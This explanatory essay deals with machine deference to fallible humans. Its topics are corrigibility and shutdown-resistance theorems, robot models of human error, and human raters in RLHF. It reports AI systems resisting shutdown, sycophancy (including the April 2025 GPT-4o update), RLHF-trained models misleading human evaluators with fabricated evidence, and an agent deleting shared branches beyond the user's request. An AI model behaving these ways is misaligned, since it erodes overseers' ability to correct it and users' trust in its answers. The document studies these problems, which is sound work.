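Always deferring loses 1.2 if the machine's confidence in its own judgement is justified and gains about 31 if it is not. A designer who sees more than about a 4 per cent chance that the machine is this overconfident should prefer a machine that always defers. The machine cannot be left to make this comparison, because it would use the calculation that is in doubt. The person in the example is not very reliable, but their errors have different causes from the machine's.

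In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues defined a corrigible machine as one that cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible machine to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to dismiss them. A company that can't dismiss anyone has a bigger problem than one whose managers may dismiss the wrong person.

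Building such a machine is difficult. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to stop their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch game assumes the machine already tries to serve people, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utilities. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), these are ranked in strict order and don't require the machine to be unsure of people's preferences.

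It is not yet known whether ordinary training would produce a machine that defers to a person who errs. Paul Christiano has argued that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make deference stable, so that small errors correct themselves. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that no result yet shows whether this view or the opposite one is correct.

Always accepting a stop order can also cause harm, because stopping isn't always safe. At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps that overrode the operators' order to cut back would probably have saved the core. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the duty to shut down relative to particular circumstances. Someone must still specify those circumstances, and a machine that judges for itself whether they apply can get that wrong too.

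A machine that refuses to start a task usually poses less risk than one that refuses to stop. *When Robots Say No* (2025) tests how people judge a robot whose supervisor tells it to carry a crate loaded beyond the robot's rated capacity. The robot can obey, explain that the lift is unsafe, or offer to fetch a dolly. A robot that refuses the lift can still let the supervisor switch it off, so the supervisor keeps control even if the robot is wrong about the crate.

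## Drones and robots that work with imperfect people, 2016 to 2026

How far a machine should defer to a person depends on how often the person errs and in which direction. In September 2019 Marius Protte, René Fahr and Daniel Quevedo tried to measure both in a simulated drone surveillance task. They paid students at Paderborn University to pilot the drone and compared each decision with a rational benchmark. Other engineers assumed that people depart from such benchmarks and designed robots to allow for this.

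### Ten junctions and a 2 per cent risk

Each pilot flew over ten road junctions in turn and could circle each one up to eight times, taking a photograph every round. The first photograph of a junction was worth 25 points. Each later round had an even chance of improving the picture, and successive improvements raised its value to 50, 70 and 80, then by 5 at a time to 100. After every round the drone had a 2 per cent chance of crashing. A crash ended the mission, but the pilot kept the points already collected. A pilot who finished with the drone intact sold it for 400 points, and every 120 points were worth one euro.

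Of the 500 students invited, 105 finished the experiment. The 57 in the closed-loop group learned after each round whether the picture had improved, then decided whether to fly another. The 48 in the open-loop group chose all their rounds in advance and learned nothing until the end.

The benchmark compares the expected gain and loss from only the next round. For a pilot with 50 points at a junction, another round adds 20 points half the time, or 10 on average. It also carries a 2 per cent risk of losing a 400-point drone, an expected loss of 8 points, so the pilot should fly another round. At 70 points, another round adds only 5 on average and the expected loss is still 8, so the pilot should move on. Pilots without feedback can't tell when they have reached 70, and their benchmark was five rounds at every junction.

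| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 652 | 510 |
| Average rounds per junction | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Drones that crashed | 53% | 69% |
| Junctions where the pilot flew past the benchmark | 44% | 42% |
| Junctions where the pilot matched it | 25% | 20% |
| Junctions where the pilot stopped short | 31% | 38% |

(The last three rows average each person's share of junctions.)

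Protte and colleagues described flying past the benchmark as overconfidence and stopping short of it as underconfidence. Only 5 of the 103 students they could classify matched the benchmark at every junction. In a separate test with real money, about two thirds of the students were classed as risk-averse and only 10 as risk-seeking, so a taste for risk does not explain the extra rounds, though risk aversion may explain some of the early stops.

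### How much the feedback helped

Much of the 142-point gap between the groups was probably due to luck rather than feedback. Every round carried the same risk, so the group that flew more rounds should have lost more drones, but it lost fewer. The scores include 400 points for selling the drone, so the difference in crashes accounts for about 64 points of the gap through sales alone. Individual scores also varied so much that the gap is only 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

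Working backwards from the last junction gives the best possible strategy, which averages 603 points with feedback and about 591 without. An ideal pilot would therefore gain only about 12 points from the feedback. The students who had feedback averaged 49 points more than an ideal pilot would expect to score, so skill cannot explain the difference.

### Whether stopping early was a mistake

The benchmark counts only the drone's sale price as the loss from a crash, but a crash at the first junction also ends the visits to the other nine. A pilot who flew just one round over each of those nine could expect 208 points from the pictures and 333 from the drone, or 541 in total. A 2 per cent risk of losing that is an expected loss of 10.8 points, more than the 10 that another round adds at 50 points. The pilot should stop at 50, which the experiment counted as underconfidence. The full calculation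 also favours stopping at 50 at each of the first six junctions, and agrees with the benchmark only at the last four.

Protte and colleagues knew that the exact rule depends on the junction, but they chose the simpler one because they thought people could not be expected to calculate the exact rule. Judging by the expected scores, the simpler rule is a good strategy.

| Strategy for a pilot with feedback | Expected score |
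|---|---|
| One round at every junction | 555 |
| Stop at 50 everywhere | 598 |
| Stop at 70 everywhere (the benchmark) | 595 |
| Stop at 50 at the first six junctions and at 70 at the last four (the best possible) | 603 |
| Eight rounds at every junction | 492 |

This benchmark works less well as a standard for judging people. A pilot who always stopped at 50 would count as underconfident at every junction but still do slightly better than the benchmark. The benchmark for pilots without feedback has a similar fault. On average, their fifth round adds 7.5 points and takes away at least 8, so those who chose four rounds were right to stop.

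The finding of overconfidence is better supported, because flying on from 70 points loses at least 3 points a round wherever it happens. Pilots who flew eight rounds everywhere would crash four times out of five and give up about 111 points, or 93 cents. The three strategies that stop at 50 or 70 differ by at most 8 points, or about 7 cents, so the students had little reason to look for the best of them. Baron had offered a similar explanation for how people divided their attention between four displays.

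### The hot hand

The hot hand fallacy is the belief that a run of successes makes another success more likely when each outcome is in fact independent of the last. The name comes from basketball. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky compared players' shots after hits with their shots after misses and found no sign of the hot streaks that fans and players believed in.

In 2018 Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that this kind of comparison is biased. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin three times and calculates the share of tosses following a head that are also heads. Six of the eight possible sequences contain a toss that follows a head. The shares are 1 for HHH, ½ for HHT, 1 for THH, and 0 for HTH, HTT and THT. Their average is 5/12, or about 42 per cent, although every toss has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. A player who scores equally often after hits and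 after misses in a short record is therefore doing better after hits than expected by chance. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this bias, the original data supported the hot hand.

That dispute is about whether basketball players really have streaks, but in the drone experiment the software made every round independent, so a pilot who expected a streak to continue was wrong. Protte and colleagues counted 84 junctions where the first three photographs took the pilot straight to 70 points. Pilots flew past the benchmark at 70 of these (83 per cent), compared with 123 of the other 260 junctions (47 per cent). Protte and colleagues concluded that the streaks had encouraged pilots to keep flying.

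However, the 260 junctions include some where the pilot stopped or crashed before reaching 70 and so could not have flown past it. The published tables don't include a count of these. If the junctions where nobody flew past the benchmark split in the same proportions as in the earlier table, the pilot stopped or crashed before reaching it at about 83. The rate at the remaining 177 would then be 69 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 36 percentage points to about 14.

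Habit could explain some of what remains. A pilot who meant to fly five rounds everywhere would continue after every three-round streak without believing anything about luck. The students without feedback saw no streaks and chose 5.1 rounds on average. But a few students with feedback wrote that they had kept flying as long as the picture kept improving.

The experiment's records might allow a better test. Some pilots reached 70 in their fourth round after failing in the second and then improving twice in a row, while others reached it in their fourth round after failing in the third. If streaks mislead people, the first group should keep flying more often than the second. In the version published in December 2020, Protte and colleagues explain why the coin-toss problem does not affect their streaks, which always start at the first photograph, but they keep the benchmark and the comparison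 with the 260 junctions.

### Drivers who misjudge one another

Unlike a drone pilot, who contends with chance, a driver has to guess what other drivers will do. Level-k models assume that each driver makes the best response to that guess, which may be wrong. In *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020), level-0 is the lowest level of reasoning, a level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is level-0, a level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is level-1, and so on. In some experiments, people have reached level 3 at most.

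Suppose two cars approach a point where two lanes become one. A level-0 driver simply keeps going. A level-1 driver expects this and brakes. A level-2 driver expects the other driver to brake and goes ahead. Two level-1 drivers who meet will both brake and lose a few seconds, but two level-2 drivers will collide, although each made the best choice for the situation they expected. An automated car that treats everyone as level-1 would also go ahead, and would risk colliding with any level-2 driver it met.

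Engineers have applied the same idea to aviation. *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (2019) cites work by Yildiz, Agogino and Brat that combined game theory with reinforcement learning to predict pilots' behaviour. Drivers also adapt to the people around them. A fixed level cannot represent this, so *Act to Reason* (2021) lets a driver's level vary.

*Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes* (2022) replaces the separate levels with a continuous scale. It compares the model with recorded traffic on US Route 101 and reports that most drivers reasoned in ways consistent with earlier studies. But a continuous scale can match more kinds of driving than three or four fixed levels, so a good match is weaker evidence that drivers think this way.

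### Robots that expect people to play safe

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compared two models a robot could use to predict what a person will do when facing a risk. One was the Boltzmann-rational model. The other, which the researchers called risk-aware, used a later version of prospect theory, in which people misjudge both probabilities and rewards.

In an online survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. Stopping was the better choice when the light had a 95 per cent chance of turning red, and accelerating was better when the chance was 5 per cent. Most people stopped in both cases. They chose correctly in 93 per cent of trials where one option was much better than the other,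 so carelessness alone does not explain their choices.

The Boltzmann-rational model never makes the worse option the more likely choice, so the closest it could get to the low-risk answers was an even split. The risk-aware model fitted those answers much better, and the two models fitted the high-risk answers about equally well. But the risk-aware model has six adjustable numbers, and each version of the question produced only one result to fit, the share of people who stopped. Kwon and colleagues also measured the fit on the same answers they had used to set those numbers. They acknowledge that a robot with too little data could overfit, which means learning chance features of a sample along with lasting patterns.

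The survey is also less relevant to safety than the example suggests. People stopped more often than the Boltzmann-rational model predicts, so an automated car using this model while waiting to turn left might wait unnecessarily. The dangerous mistake would be to expect a driver to stop when they are about to run the light. Kwon and colleagues tested the models on such reckless drivers only with simulated data.

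Their second task had a person and a robot arm stack cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people who answered online chose the stable tower. Calling this suboptimal is harsh, because the alternative was worth only one point more on average and anyone with an ordinary dislike of risk would do the same. Expected utility theory counts that dislike as rational.

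Prospect theory does not automatically predict the stable tower either. With the typical parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a 20 per cent chance is weighted as about 26 per cent, and the unstable tower has the higher value, 15.7 to 14.0. The risk-aware robot predicted the stable tower because it had learned its parameter values from people who chose that tower.

Ten people then built towers with a real robot arm, and chose the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The robot that assumed Boltzmann rationality often reached for the cup its partner wanted and had to replan its movement. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance, which Kwon and colleagues used as a sign of safety. Predicting the right tower helped, at least in this small group, but a robot that merely counted which tower people usually built might have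 done as well without any theory of risk.

The risk-aware robot also needs the reward and probability of each option. It could learn from experience how often a tower falls, but a car at a junction can't measure how late the other driver is.

### A robot that notices when its predictions fail

A robot can also allow for errors that nobody has described in advance. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues gave a small flying robot a Boltzmann-rational model of a person walking to a goal. The robot kept revising b, which measures how rational the person is. The researchers interpreted b as the robot's confidence in its own model, because the robot's predictions can be wrong even when the person is behaving sensibly, for example by walking around a coffee spill that the robot can't see.

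Suppose the person is 5 metres from the goal and can step one metre forwards, left, right or back. In the robot's model, the value of a step is minus the total distance the person would walk to the goal if they started with that step, so a forward step is worth −5, a sideways step about −6.1 and a backward step −7. If b is 2, the model predicts that the person will step forwards 81 per cent of the time and left 9 per cent. If b is 0.1, the figures are 28 and 25 per cent.

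1. It holds a probability for each possible value of b. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values, but two are enough here, and they start out equally likely.
2. It watches one movement and works out how probable that movement was under each value of b.
3. It multiplies each old probability by this figure and rescales the results so that they add up to one. After a forward step, the probability that b is 2 becomes 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.28), or 74 per cent.
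4. It moves the probabilities slightly closer together, so that old observations gradually count for less.
5. It predicts where the person will be at each future moment, averaging over the values of b. It rejects any planned position where the chance of a collision is above 1 per cent, and then starts again with the next movement.

The table follows a person who takes two steps forwards and then turns left. (It leaves out the fourth stage and keeps the value of each kind of step the same throughout.)

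| Latest step | Probability that b is 2 | Predicted chance that the next step is to the left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 17% |
| Forwards | 74% | 13% |
| Forwards | 89% | 11% |
| Left | 75% | 13% |
| Left | 52% | 16% |
| Left | 28% | 20% |

As confidence falls, the predictions spread in every direction, more positions exceed the 1 per cent limit, and the robot keeps a wider margin. It still assigns equal probability to a step to the right and a step to the left, because it has not learned where the person is going. A robot that only needs to keep clear can manage without this information. But the robot's confidence was highest just before the person turned, so this method can respond to a departure from the model only after it has begun.

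Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated flying robot. They compared the adaptive robot with one whose confidence was fixed high and one whose confidence was fixed low.

| What the robot did not know | Distance kept from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | similar for all three | similar for all three |
| A coffee spill in the person's path | greatest for the adaptive robot | shortest for the adaptive robot |
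| One of the person's goals | similar for all three | shortest for the adaptive robot, by several seconds |

The adaptive robot was safer in one of the three settings and no less safe in the others. The walkers were recorded, so they could not react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration, not a measured comparison.

The 1 per cent limit is weaker than it sounds, because it applies only to the moment when a collision is most likely, not to the whole flight. If ten moments each carried an independent risk of 1 per cent, the total would be nearly 10 per cent. In practice the moments are not independent, because a person who is out of the way now will probably be out of the way a moment later. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate tends to be optimistic, but reply that the robot can plan again as the risk rises. That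 helps only if the robot can move out of the way in time, and theirs planned for speeds of up to 0.25 metres per second in each direction, while the person walked at about 1 metre per second.

### Tests and successors, 2025 and 2026

A robot that tracks several people needs to make these calculations quickly. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) followed 8,192 simulated futures at once on a graphics processor. The robot estimated the person's goal and b together. It could update its predictions for one person about 125 times a second, some 300 times faster than a plain version of the same program on an ordinary processor.

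In tests, a wheeled robot shared a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people, who walked between goals the robot had not been given. With five people, the robot made 11 predictions a second and averaged 0.7 metres per second. With two people and a different planner, it made 45 predictions a second and reached 1.1 metres per second, much closer to walking pace.

At first the robot was too cautious, because the positions it predicted for several people filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues solved this by having it assume that anyone standing still would not suddenly move off at speed. This makes the robot more useful but less cautious about people who do set off without warning. Their planner also tolerated a collision risk of just under 10 per cent at any one moment, compared with 1 per cent in the earlier work.

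Lu and colleagues observed near-misses, which they attribute to errors in tracking people and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour. They also noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot, a response the model leaves out. They don't report the number of near-misses or compare the robot with one whose confidence was fixed, so the experiment shows that the method can run fast enough among real people, but not how much safety it adds.

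A robot that relies on people to make way needs to account for those who may not. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) describes a robot that estimates how likely a person is to be concerned about danger. The robot revises this estimate after each movement and uses it to predict the chance of a collision. A low estimate means that the person may not look after their own safety, whereas a low b indicates only that something is wrong with the predictions.

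*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) drops the assumption that people prefer the best route. For each possible goal, the robot gives equal weight to every valid way of reaching it and calculates how likely the person's latest action would be. It also looks for points where people with different goals would act differently, because the person's next action there reveals the most about their goal.

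Suppose someone in a corridor turns right. The office is only to the right, while the kitchen is a short walk to the left or a longer one to the right. The robot's model starts with both goals equally likely. If it assumes that a person going to the kitchen would take the long way one time in ten, the probability of the office rises to 91 per cent. If it gives the two kitchen routes equal weight, the probability rises to 67 per cent. A robot using the second assumption is less likely to misread someone who likes the longer walk, but it will usually need to observe people for longer to predict with confidence where they are going.

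## People who rate and approve the work of large AI models, 2022 to 2026

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, AI companies have relied on some people to rate a model's answers during training and on others to approve what a trained AI agent does, such as deleting a file or changing a program. A chatbot can repeat what it learned from a rater's mistake to millions of users, whereas a robot that misjudges someone in a corridor affects only the people nearby.

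### How a rater's error becomes a target

RLHF trains a chatbot much as Christiano and colleagues trained their game-playing agents, using a reward model that learns to predict people's choices. Developers want correct and useful answers, but the training depends only on the reward model's scores, which imitate people's judgements, including their mistakes.

Training can also make a rare mistake common, because it favours high-scoring answers. Suppose one answer in a hundred is wrong but so convincing that the reward model scores it above every correct answer. Someone who reads a single answer will see such a mistake 1 per cent of the time. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With 32 answers, it selects a mistake of this kind 1 − 0.99³², or 28 per cent, of the time, and with 500 answers, over 99 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning has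 a similar effect over many small steps.

A low error rate among raters doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the trained model. An engineer who treats raters' errors as harmless noise, as in the Boltzmann-rational model, has to assume that raters don't consistently favour any particular kind of wrong answer.

### Sycophancy in five assistants

An assistant is sycophantic if it seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a false claim. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found this behaviour in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of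 questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

To see whether raters were responsible, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. A language model labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

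The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions, and compared answers that corrected the user with answers that agreed convincingly. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The bare corrections may also have scored lower partly because they explained nothing.

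People did the same comparison with the explained corrections. They tended to choose the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody else's misconception, so vanity can't explain their errors. They had no internet access and chose wrongly because they couldn't tell which answer was right.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters were not the only cause. During reinforcement learning, some forms of sycophancy increased while others did not. Sharma and colleagues also found that the reward model selected sycophantic answers less often when they put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation it scored.

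### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

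The update had added a reward signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to answers. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

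A user who clicks thumbs-up is less well placed to notice flattery than Sharma's crowd-workers were, because the user is the one being flattered. The click also records only how the user feels at that moment. Someone whom a chatbot encourages to leave a job on impulse approves the advice before seeing the consequences.

OpenAI had checks that could have caught the problem. The new model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the experts' impressions and released the update.

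The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups by flattering users would also do well in the trial.

OpenAI said the release was the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements look good. Its account is candid but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how much from the other parts of the update.

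### Raters' choices in data examined in 2026

Agreeing with a user is often right, as when the user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of raters' comparisons did not separate such cases from agreement with false claims, so it could not show how far raters reward the latter.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study published in October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tried to separate them. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On a sample of 299 answers, the model's verdicts matched those of most human judges 92 per cent of the time. The researchers applied the model to three sets of human choices.

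| Data | Who chose | Chosen answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowd-workers acting as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | people in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, raters in the first two sets chose it about 59 per cent of the time, and raters in the third set chose it 52 per cent of the time. This preference was often strongest when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them.

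In the Chatbot Arena data, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost when users made invalid claims about morals or other people, compared with 14.2 points for valid factual claims. The margin for the more agreeable answer also rose with the stakes, from 7.8 points when the claim mattered little to 16.3 when it mattered a lot. In the HH-RLHF data, it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose. Only the HH-RLHF figures fit the assumption, common in reward inference, that people judge more carefully when more depends on the answer.

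The same raters might behave differently under other instructions. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick a favourite, while Community Alignment was designed to study people's values. A developer can therefore reduce the bias by changing whom it asks and how, or by giving less weight to the kinds of claims where raters tend to reward a model for agreeing when it should not.

Replacing people with an AI judge would not by itself solve the problem. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions either stressed or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often.

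The largest effect they measured came after training, when placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. Changing the raters would not remove this effect, though better ratings might make a model more resistant to it.

### Raters who were wrong more often after training

Besides flattering people, a model could learn to exploit what they fail to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

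In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and gave an argument for its answer. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it. They could run it and write their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

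| Task and source of the training reward | Raters' errors before | Raters' errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story, choices from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Program, its two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, people did worse than a coin toss. The students put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

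Wen and colleagues also found that, on the stories, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. Those tests were usually few and simple, and wrong programs often passed all of them. The researchers had designed the training reward to imitate this habit, because in an earlier trial students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

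Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, questioned whether the training was realistic. They report that the stories averaged thousands of tokens (pieces of words), but the model received fewer than 500 tokens of each during training. In about 87 per cent of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

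When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training on the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. Accuracy stayed close to chance when they cut the stories again, so missing information explains much of the original model's failure to improve. But the original model had also become less accurate as its reward rose. The newer model did not, even with the cut stories, so missing information doesn't explain everything.

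A made-up example shows why the missing text matters. Suppose raters approve 90 per cent of correct answers, 40 per cent of clumsy wrong ones and 65 per cent of polished wrong ones. A model that can find the correct answer gets the most approval by giving it. A model that can't find it can still raise its approval from 40 to 65 per cent by polishing its mistakes, so the same raters who train the first model to be right train this one to mislead.

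The original experiment is therefore good evidence of what can happen when a model cannot solve a problem and its judges cannot check the answer, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces this result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human tests or retrain the model on programs, where the cuts were less severe, so the programming result is weakened but not overturned. They also accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. The practical risk is greatest on problems where a model often fails and raters struggle to notice, which are also the problems developers most want AI to solve.

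### Persuasion by volume

If people could argue as well as machines, developers might still be able to protect raters by hiring experts to point out the flaws in persuasive answers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with some of the most persuasive people they could find, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes.

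Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy before and after a text conversation with a human debater or an AI system. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity.

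The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from the amount of text it produced. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

These experiments did not test raters. The researchers told the AI to persuade, and the volunteers were not trying to find errors. But a rater with three minutes to judge a long answer also faces many claims and can check only a few. A length limit might therefore help raters as it helped the debaters. It could also remove details that an expert needs to spot a mistake, so a developer would have to test it on answers with known faults.

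### Prospect theory in the training formula

Some researchers have tried to build people's biases into training instead of assuming that raters are rational. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) based a training method on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a label of desirable or undesirable on each answer, so it can learn from a thumbs-up without a second answer for comparison.

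*SLIME* (2026), a paper on another training method, sets out the formula. Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss that training tries to reduce is

desirable answer: d × (1 − S(r − z))

undesirable answer: u × S(r − z)

Here r is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the current model and its probability under the starting model. The reference point z is roughly the average of r over the model's answers. S is the S-shaped curve S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), and d and u are weights.

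Suppose z is 0, d is 1 and users have marked an answer desirable. The loss starts at 0.50. It falls to 0.33 if training doubles the answer's probability, to 0.20 after a second doubling and to 0.11 after a third. Each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before, much as each further gain from the reference point matters less in prospect theory.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found in experiments that KTO performed as well as or better than methods that learn from pairs of answers. They suggest that such methods work "in part because they reflect human biases in decision-making". The performance is a reason to use KTO but weak evidence for that explanation. The formula lacks much of prospect theory, including the exaggeration of small probabilities. Engineers can also set d and u to make up for having many more labels of one kind than the other, whereas Tversky and Kahneman estimated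 their weight on losses from people's choices. And r measures a change in the model's probabilities, which no user experiences as a gain or a loss.

The shape of the curve could help for a simpler reason, one that doesn't depend on Kahneman and Tversky's findings about gambling. The curve is steepest near the reference point and almost flat far from it. Once the model makes an answer 50 times more probable than before, a new label on that answer has only about a thirteenth of the effect it would have had at the start, so a few mistaken labels do little damage.

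It would also weaken some good labels. If most users have rewarded a flattering answer, a late thumbs-down from someone who recognises the flattery has little effect. KTO includes a theory of how people value outcomes, but it assumes the labels are correct. When raters mark a falsehood as desirable, KTO makes the model more likely to produce it, as any other method would.

Researchers could test whether prospect theory explains KTO's success by keeping the labels fixed and varying the curve. The explanation would gain support if a curve fitted to people's measured choices did better than other curves that flatten in the same way.

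### Ninety-three per cent approval

An AI agent can run commands on a user's computer, so a developer may have it ask for permission first. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does this by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. It doesn't explain how Anthropic calculated the figure.

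A high approval rate does not in itself show that users are careless. Safety depends on how many harmful requests they approve, which the overall rate does not measure. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the user refuses 70, the approval rate is 93 per cent whether the user stopped all ten harmful actions or none of them.

Clicking without reading can be rational, just as an operator can have good reason to respond slowly to an alarm that is usually wrong. If one request in 1,000 causes damage that takes two hours to repair, a user who approves everything unread loses an average of 7.2 seconds per request, less than the ten seconds they might need to read it. If the repair takes a hundred hours, the average loss is six minutes. But the user may not know which kind of request it is until they read it.

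Some harmful requests for approval look much like what the user asked for. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A user who glanced at the request would have seen an agent deleting branches, as instructed.

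Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's oversight of an AI agent changes with experience. New users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. People who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

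We would expect this pattern if people learn to save their attention for the moments that need it. They stop approving every small step and watch for signs that the work is going wrong. On Sheridan and Verplank's list, they move from level 5, approving each action, to level 6, stopping the actions they object to. This is risky if the agent can do lasting damage before anyone reacts.

The figures don't show that experienced users interrupt at the right moments. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group. Anthropic also notes that part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences as they learn it. A better test would compare how often beginners and experienced users stop harmful actions.

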